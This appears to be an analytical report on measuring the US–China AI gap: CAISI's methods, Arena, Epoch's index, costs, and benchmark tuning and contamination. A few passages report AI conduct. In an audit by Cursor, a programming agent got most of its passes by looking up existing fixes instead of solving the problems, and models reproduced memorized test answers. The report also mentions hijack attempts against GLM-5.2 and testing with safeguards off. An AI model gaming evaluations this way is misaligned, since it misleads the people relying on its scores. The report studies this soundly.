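The way CAISI ran the tests could also have created part of the gap. In July it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for the mathematics benchmarks and noted that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. That difference is larger than nearly all the gaps between models on those tests. CAISI also acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, tools and limits on computing.

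For agent tasks, CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent program with the same limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An output token counts as 1, a new input token as 0.25, and a repeated input token as 0.02. The limit was one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. Identical limits are fair in one sense, but a model that reasons at length will run out sooner. CAISI doesn't report how often V4 reached the limit, so readers can't tell whether a higher one would have helped it.

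The US evaluators reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which is their evidence that the setup wasn't faulty. This rules out many errors, such as corrupted weights or a badly wrong setting. But GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so a model can score well on it even if the agent program parses its tool calls incorrectly. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's agent results would have been a stronger check. Still, a fault in the agent program couldn't explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2, which didn't use that program.

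The largest gap, in cybersecurity, is based partly on an estimate. CAISI gave V4 only some of the 285 challenges and used item response theory to estimate its score on the full set, which is the 32 percent in the table. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on the test two months later, compared with 70.5 percent for GPT-5.5, so there was a large gap even without this estimate.

Repeat measurements suggest that differences in test setup affect scores, but by less than the main gaps between models. CAISI reported a score of 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in its July 8 report and 24 percent in the joint report two weeks later. A three-point difference can change the ranking of closely matched models, but it is too small to explain why GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

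In its July assessments, CAISI ran the American models with some safeguards off so that they would refuse fewer cyber tasks. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the American models, because the public versions have the safeguards on.

### Private tests and a national stake

CAISI has published a short description of PortBench and promised a longer one, but outsiders can't look for faulty tasks or see whether the choice of programs favors one developer. The same secrecy helps keep developers from tuning their models to the test, as it does with NIST's face photographs. But PortBench takes more judgment to build and score than a face test, because CAISI had to decide which programs to include and what counts as a working copy.

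CAISI also did not keep its private tasks equally secret from all developers. It ran the Chinese models in its July report on its own servers, so Z.ai never saw the tasks. But it tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services, so those companies' computers received them. There is no evidence that either company trained on the tasks, and contracts may forbid it. A Chinese developer would still have grounds to object if the same tasks appeared in later comparisons.

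In response to the charge that it picked favorable tests, CAISI says it fixed its benchmark suite before seeing V4's results. This matters because V4's ranking depends heavily on three tests. But it doesn't completely remove the problem, because the 2025 report had already found the largest gaps in cybersecurity and software engineering, so CAISI knew where Chinese models tended to do badly when it chose the suite for V4. It still had good reasons to include both domains, since they matter to national security and to customers.

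The published intervals show how much a score might change with a different sample of similar tasks. In CAISI's July report, V4 scored 43.8 ± 5.4 on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0 ± 2.6, a gap that chance is very unlikely to explain. On FrontierScience, V4 scored 73.5 ± 3.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0 ± 2.9, and chance could account for the whole gap. The intervals don't measure how the results would change if CAISI replaced a whole benchmark or gave a domain half the weight.

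Critics can also point to CAISI's interest in the result. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the unit's duties evaluating "U.S. and adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". The unit is also the industry's main point of contact in the government, and works closely with the American companies whose models it evaluates.

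CAISI's interest in the result doesn't make its numbers wrong, and several of its findings favored Chinese models. It reported that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable OpenAI model on most tests, and that none of the publicly available attacks it tried hijacked GLM-5.2. UK AISI's separate tests found a similar lag in cyber capability for GLM-5.2, though Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI, a research group outside both governments, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3.

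A national stake in the outcome is more likely to affect what an agency measures and how it describes the results than to change the scores. For example, the 2025 report uses the phrase "over 20 percent more tasks." On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7 percent of tasks and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 54.8 percent. Opus 4 solved 22 percent more tasks, but the gap is only 12 percentage points, and a reader could easily take the phrase to mean a gap of 20 points.

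### Comparing costs

In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in both cost and performance. It based the cost claim on one American model, which cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's for similar results across 13 benchmarks. Seven months later, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53 percent less expensive to 41 percent more expensive.

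Both results depend on the American model chosen for the comparison. For V4, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It is a reasonable match, with an overall score of 749 against V4's 800, but the comparison leaves out the expensive American models. A company switching from GPT-5.5 to V4 would save much more but get a weaker model.

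The kind of work matters as well, because the two developers price tokens differently. These were their prices per million tokens.

| | New input | Repeated input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Reading 100,000 tokens of new documents and writing 10,000 would cost about 21 cents with V4 and 12 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent that reads 50,000 new tokens, rereads a total of two million tokens of its earlier work, and writes 20,000 would cost about 19 cents with V4 and 28 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. These examples assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which they seldom do.

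CAISI handled that last problem by measuring the actual expense only on tasks that both models solved. This keeps a model from appearing cheaper because it failed hard tasks cheaply, but it also leaves out the money a customer spends on failed attempts. Since V4's weights are public, a large company can also run the model on its own machines, where the cost depends on hardware and electricity rather than DeepSeek's prices.

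### A chart with two countries

NIST's face recognition table lists developers, who all enter on the same terms regardless of country. Readers can sort the developers by country, but NIST doesn't give results for each nation.

CAISI's charts have one line for the United States and one for China, so they leave out models from countries such as France and South Korea, however good those models are. Each line follows only record-setting models, so it shows the performance of a country's best developer at a given time, not the typical one. After testing Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models near the frontier. Another strong Chinese developer would not change China's measured lag behind the United States unless its model set a new national record.

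CAISI also has different access to American and Chinese models. Under voluntary agreements, American developers can give it versions with safeguards switched off, but it tests Chinese models in whatever form is available. Chinese developers don't apply to be tested, and once a model's weights are public, they can't choose which version CAISI runs.

DeepSeek couldn't keep V4 out of CAISI's report, whereas Amazon and Google could stay out of the face recognition test and leave a misleading picture of American ability. But CAISI has this advantage only while Chinese developers publish their best models. With limited access to Kimi K3, the testers based their estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark, and its margin of error was wider than for any other model on the chart. If Moonshot or DeepSeek stopped releasing weights, CAISI would have to use their online services, and running PortBench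 that way would give the private questions to the developers it was testing.

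## Other estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI

CAISI's 2026 reports put China's overall lag at six to eight months. Researchers outside the US government have studied many of the same models and reported gaps from a few weeks to most of a year, and some express the gap as a percentage. The estimates differ in who writes the tasks, who judges the answers, and how the results are combined into one number.

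### Votes on Arena

The best-known percentage estimate of the gap is 2.7 percent, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a university institute's annual survey of the field. That was the lead of the best American model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, over the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, in March 2026. The report concludes that the gap has "effectively closed".

The scores come from Arena, a website where anyone can type their own question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, which were 1,503 for Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for Dola-Seed. A 39-point lead corresponds to odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, so voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time, excluding ties.

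Dividing 39 by 1,464 gives 2.7 percent, but that percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the scores would predict the same votes, but the gap would be 8.4 percent. The Next Web (2026) set the 2.7 percent beside gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in 2023 and reported that the gap had collapsed, but the two sets of figures are in different units and can't be compared. Arena's earlier scores are a better guide. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 was only five points behind the American leader, so on this measure the gap had grown by March 2026.

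The gap had shrunk again by early September, when Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 1,507 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 1,489, according to IT之家's weekly summary of the rankings, *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Opus 4.6, by then seven months old, was two points behind Fable 5. Voters could barely tell those two apart, which suggests that everyday questions no longer separate strong models well, whatever country they come from.

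Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, also expresses the gap as a percentage. It estimated 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, citing Chinese models' places in the LiveBench ranking, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was 3 percent, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) attributes to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. That month, a newer version of V4.1 Flash scored 45 percent below the leader on another index.

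### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch chooses which benchmarks go in, but a statistical model determines how much each one counts. The method resembles CAISI's, except that it uses a model's total score on each benchmark and gives every benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(-slope × (ability - difficulty)))

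A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well, so it has more influence on their ratings. Epoch fixed the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

To measure the lag, Epoch takes the best Chinese model on each day and finds when the leading American model was last at about the same level. From 2023 to December 2025 the lag averaged seven months. It was never less than four months, and it peaked at 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

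A lag measured every day grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, and by December no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, which scored 146.8. The measured lag therefore kept growing through the autumn, even though several Chinese companies released new models. An estimate made on the day of a release, like CAISI's, leaves out this waiting time and tends to be lower.

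Epoch AI has a more recent estimate for open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months and eight ECI points between January and May 2026. Epoch AI puts the frontier's average pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points would take almost seven months. Both figures can be right because a major American release adds several points to the gap at once, while the lag in months grows only as time passes.

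The commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, using results published by Epoch and Moonshot. That score is between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The true uncertainty is much larger than this range, because the 90 percent interval for K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2, and the frontier takes almost four months to advance that far at 14 points a year.

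### Artificial Analysis changes its tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a weighted average of each model's scores on nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter of the total. The company picks the tests and sets the weights by hand. It wrote some of the tests itself, including AA-Briefcase, in which a model works through simulated business projects that last several weeks. Others come from American companies such as Cognition, which wrote a test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes.

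In July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It ranked third, within three points of the top model (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). On this index, scaling01 estimated K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months, about a third of its lag on the ECI. By extending the trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

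Three months later the company replaced or upgraded five of its tests. Questions or answers that developers can't see now account for 60 percent of the index. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models with available weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32.

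As with CAISI's results, tuning to public tests could explain the wider gap, but so could the extra weight the company gave to long practical tasks. Chinese models also don't trail on every private test. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported that V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent on Cognition's private test, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 percent. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on the whole index.

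An earlier revision of the index had already reversed the order of two Chinese models. In April, Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 (Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026)). By June, their scores on the revised index were 43 and 44 (Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026)). Comparing K2.6's April score with K3's July score would suggest a gain of three points, but the gain was about 13 on the same version of the index.

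A Chinese developer might also object to the index's use of English and to the judges of AA-Briefcase, which are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to reduce any bias toward a judge's own model family, but none of them is a Chinese model. The effect is probably modest, since K3 came second to Fable 5 on an earlier version of that test.

### Developers' own reports

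*Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot said K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. The company published results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks test vision or agent tasks, and none tests cybersecurity, biology or work with very long documents. Few test difficult mathematics. When Epoch ran its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Counting wins also treats a half-point lead the same as a 20-point lead.

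Moonshot's results are still useful because they show where K3 is strong, and some of those strengths also appear in outside tests. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's votes on web page design, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), though a vote on web pages is far too narrow to support that headline.

### Chinese testing bodies

Several Chinese institutions test models on a large scale. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) runs a platform called FlagEval, and Shanghai AI Laboratory maintains OpenCompass, which offers open-source testing tools and public rankings. Both have tested American models. In December 2024 BAAI published results for more than 100 Chinese and foreign models. ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie came first and second on its subjective test of Chinese-language ability, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview. On questions with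 fixed answers, OpenAI's o1-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro led. These models are now long out of date, but the different rankings show how much a test's language and grading method can matter.

Chinese testers have the opposite access problem from CAISI. They can download most Chinese models, but they can only use the leading American ones through online services, which exposes their private test questions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer those services in mainland China. Chinese testers also have no equivalent of CAISI's agreements with American developers, so they can't test those companies' models before release or with the safeguards off.

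The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, also evaluates AI models. China Daily reported that its former president, Yu Xiaohui, told an interviewer that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign rivals in basic abilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. His assessment is an expert opinion, not a test result, but it agrees with CAISI's finding that the gap is small on some skills and large on others.

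Chinese experts disagree about the gap roughly as much as American experts do. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts it at two to three months. 虎嗅's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an essay based mainly on users' experience, estimates that China needs one to two more years to catch up on long, complex programming tasks. In the United States, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI" (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). Interconnects' *Kimi K3* puts the gap at perhaps three to five months.

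### How a gap can shrink in points and grow in months

Suppose the American frontier gains a quarter of a unit of ability every month. The best Chinese model is four months behind in the first January and eight months behind a year later. The table gives their scores on an easy test (difficulty 0) and a hard one (difficulty 3), calculated using the formula above with a slope of one.

| | First January | One year later |
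|---|---|---|
| Chinese lag | 4 months | 8 months |
| Ability, American and Chinese | 1 and 0 | 4 and 2 |
| Scores on the easy test | 73% and 50% | 98% and 88% |
| Gap on the easy test | 23 points | 10 points |
| Scores on the hard test | 12% and 5% | 73% and 27% |
| Gap on the hard test | 7 points | 46 points |

China's lag has doubled, but the easy test alone would suggest it was catching up fast. The American model has almost no room left to improve on that test, so the Chinese model closes in on its score even while falling further behind in ability. The hard test shows the reverse, with a gap that looks small at first because both models score near zero.

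A lag in months avoids the ceiling but depends on how fast the leader is improving. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to gain eight points. At six points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for models that don't reason at length before answering, it would take 16 months. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the frontier's pace nearly doubled in April 2024. Such an acceleration can eventually halve a lag in months even if the gap in ability stays the same. If American progress slowed, China's lag could grow even if its models fell no further behind in ability.

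All these lags are also backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking gap measures how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, around March 2027. That is a forward gap of 11 months, about twice K3's backward gap. It is much less certain, because it assumes that the Chinese trend will continue.

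### Models the public can't use

Every index so far compares models by their release dates, but developers finish models earlier and keep some to themselves. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, in June, about three and a half months after employees had Mythos Preview.

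What matters for the national gap is the difference between the two countries' delays:

true lag = public lag + American delay - Chinese delay

If the public lag is five months, and American companies hold their models for three and a half months before release while Chinese companies hold theirs for one, the true lag is seven and a half months. The American delay is known roughly for one model. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows their delay, so the one month is only an illustration. American developers probably wait longer, partly because they do more safety testing, but a Chinese company or military laboratory could have a strong model that it has never announced.

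Adding Mythos Preview to the American side doesn't change K3's backward-looking lag on the ECI, and neither would adding a more capable Anthropic model, because K3 would still be level with the same older OpenAI models.

### Copying, cost, computing capacity and adoption

Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models. Beijing calls the accusation baseless, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). A test measures what a model can do regardless of how it learned, but how it learned matters for predicting the gap. If Chinese developers rely heavily on the outputs of American models, they can't easily get ahead, and they would slow down if they lost access.

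Nobody has measured how large that effect is. scaling01 noticed that leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since the autumn of 2025 and suggested distillation as one cause, along with other explanations, including that it is easier to follow than to lead. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that K3's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources, but warned that distillation can produce good test scores without equal understanding.

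Claims about cost vary as widely as claims about ability. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that Chinese companies price comparable models at a tenth of the American level. Artificial Analysis measured the average cost of one task in its index in July:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 |
| Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 |
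| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |

K3 cost only a tenth less than GPT-5.6 Sol but about half as much as Opus 4.8. The far cheaper models were weaker.

A country with ten times as many chips as a rival could run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model. No index of model ability includes this advantage. China also gets less from some of its chips because, as Yu explained, domestic ones often use incompatible software, and developers lose time adapting their models.

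China does better on some measures of adoption. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, with about 85 trillion tokens. Chinese models made up about 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, over the year covered by 虎嗅. Neither figure measures market share, because many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a download doesn't mean anyone uses the model. Still, if Ding is right that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, these figures are a better guide to long-run economic strength than a benchmark lead of a few points. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) similarly argues that cheap open models help China deploy AI in its factories, an advantage that benchmarks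 don't measure.

### Choosing a measure for a decision

Export controls are supposed to slow China down, so officials need to track the lag in months on tests that stay the same for years. Artificial Analysis's index doesn't suit this purpose because its tests change too often. CAISI's and Epoch's scales work better because both can link old tests to new ones. Even a growing lag wouldn't prove that the controls were responsible. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. If the lag grows, officials will need data on chips and on access to American models to separate the effects of these two causes.

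An agency or company buying a model needs to know the success rate and cost on its own kind of work, and has little use for an estimate of the national gap. One category of Artificial Analysis's index may be a reasonable place to start. A hospital that has to keep records on its own computers might choose the best model it can download, even if that model is a year behind the frontier.

An average over mathematics, web design and office work is of little help in judging military and cyber risk, which depends on whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. A model that can break into a power company's network is a threat even if its country is a year behind. Defenders also need the forward-looking gap to estimate how long they have to fix their software before anyone can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview. By scaling01's estimate, that will happen between late December 2026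 and June 2027. Defenders may have less time than that, because the estimate is for overall ability and CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall.

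## How AI developers tune for benchmarks, and models that notice tests

Face recognition companies can enter a prototype they never sell and advertise only their best category. AI developers have more ways to raise a score, because many AI tests are public and developers can privately try out a model on some of them first. If developers in one country do this more than those in another, part of the measured gap between the countries comes from test preparation.

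### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Stanford HAI based its 2.7 percent gap on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million of these contests on the site, then called Chatbot Arena, from January 2024 to April 2025. The contests covered 243 models from 42 developers.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about the ranking site Arena, found that developers could put several unreleased versions of a model on the site under false names, see how each one scored, and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main ranking, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on the ranking for models that handle images. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes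 on Arena and, by their account, had never tested private versions there before this study.

To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

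Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference in their scores was noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher of two such scores still gains from it.

### Why the best of many equal models scores too high

Suppose a model's true score is 1,400, and each test of it is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single test gives 1,400 on average. A developer who tests two copies and keeps the better result gets 1,390 only if both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score is then

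0.75 × 1,410 + 0.25 × 1,390 = 1,405

The extra five points come entirely from throwing away the lower score.

Real errors follow a bell curve and shrink as votes accumulate. Against evenly matched opponents, the typical error after n votes is about 347/√n points, which is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The table shows how much a developer gains on average by testing identical copies and publishing the highest score.

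| Copies tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 variants in another. Chance can't produce gains that large with thousands of votes. The simulation produces them because its variants differ in true score, and Arena objects that the researchers chose the size of those differences arbitrarily.

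Arena also argues that choosing a truly better model is not a distortion, and that any part of a score due to luck shrinks as people keep voting after the release. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high, another 9,000 votes reduce the error to about 3 points. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, Arena planned to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

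This deals with luck, but it doesn't help if the winning variant is better only at pleasing voters, because new voters will prefer it too. Singh and colleagues offer some evidence that developers could train models to please voters. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions, with answers judged by an AI model, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

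Some developers also receive more Arena conversations than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of them, while 83 open-weight models together got 30 percent. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so if this data helps developers raise their scores, Arena probably overstated the American lead slightly in 2025.

### The Llama 4 entry

The clearest case of a developer entering one model and releasing another comes from Meta, an American company. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and an experimental version of it took second place on Arena behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That version was optimized for conversation, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, and people could not download it. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick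 AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. Meta's announcement, also reproduced there, did attribute the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", but many readers would not have realized that this was a different model from the one on offer.

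Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Luck of the kind shown in the table above could move a model a few places, but not 30.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

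SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before a programmer fixed it. It writes its own fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after experts removed problems from an earlier set because their tests were unfair.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them:

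- In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test needs a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features that the description had not asked for.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other faults.

That makes 82 faulty problems, or about 16 percent of the full set. If a model can pass those only by guessing or remembering what the tests require, skill alone would get it to about 84 percent at most.

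OpenAI found signs of memorization in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the Django project had added the parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini supplied the fix with the right line numbers. The audit shows that all three had been trained on part of the test, but OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model could reproduce, so the effect on their scores is unknown. The audit included no Chinese models.

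The tests also accept wrong answers. For *SWE-ABS* (2026), researchers wrote stricter tests for 251 of the 500 problems, and these tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions. The five leading programming agents lost 14.6 points on average, all of the top 30 changed rank, and the leader fell to fifth. Even a correct solution may not be good enough to use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the projects' maintainers would reject many solutions that pass the tests.

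In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on SWE-bench Verified, a flawed benchmark that OpenAI had stopped using two months earlier. V4 scored only seven points below GPT-5.5 on it. Removing it would leave PortBench as the only software test and raise the equally weighted average gap between the two models from 20.0 to 22.7 points, so including it made the Chinese model look slightly closer to GPT-5.5.

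### What replaced it

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of these tasks were broken too. An automated review found 200 faulty tasks, and a team of engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict and others were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass, so OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

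Agents can also look up answers while they work. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, points out that an agent with open access to the internet or a project's history may find the known fix to an old bug instead of solving it. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) reports that Cursor audited 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and found that 63 percent of its successes came from retrieving an existing fix. When Cursor removed the history and cut off the internet, the score fell by 14 points. It would have fallen by almost two-thirds if the model had needed to look up all those fixes, so the model could probably have solved most of those problems itself.

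Artificial Analysis's index showed Chinese models lagging slightly in July 2026. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE. DeepSWE has 113 problems from the company Datacurve. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that older benchmark "Flawed".

### Old tests and new ones

A model that has memorized a test should do worse on new questions of the same kind. DeepSWE's makers say they wrote its problems from scratch. The table compares early DeepSWE scores with CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified.

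| Model | Country | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | United States | 79% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | United States | 73% | 24% |

V4 matched GPT-5.4 mini on the old problems but solved only a third as many of the new ones. That gap would be consistent with DeepSeek having tuned V4 to the older test. But China's Kimi K2.6 also scored 24 percent on DeepSWE, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 10. The leaderboard lists maximum or very high reasoning settings for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini and no setting for V4, so V4 may have had less time to reason. DeepSWE is also much harder than SWE-bench Verified, so every model would score lower on it even if none had memorized anything.

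Annual exams are more closely matched in difficulty. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, has new questions every year, and human contestants did slightly better in 2025 than in 2024. According to Artificial Analysis's figures, seven Chinese models scored an average of 13.7 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while twelve Western models, all but one of them American, scored an average of 4.5 points lower.

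This is the most direct evidence that Chinese models lose more on new questions, but it is weak. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3 lost only 2 points and MiniMax-M1 lost 24, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lost 9. With so few models and such large differences within each group, chance could explain the result. Most of the models also came out after the 2025 exam, so developers could have trained on both sets of questions.

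Two other groups' scores on the same exams show a smaller difference or almost none. The table gives the average drop as a share of the 2024 score.

| Tester | Chinese models | Western models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 21% | 10% |
| GAIR | 19% | 16% |
| Vals | 11% | 11% |

### Test questions in Chinese training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported on four Chinese base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet turned into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer, and none of it was in the input. Ordinary skill can't explain such a match,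 especially when the model also copies a spelling mistake from the original.

The table shows how much of HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, each model reproduced. It also gives the average score on 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Developer | HumanEval leaked | Original average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
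| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
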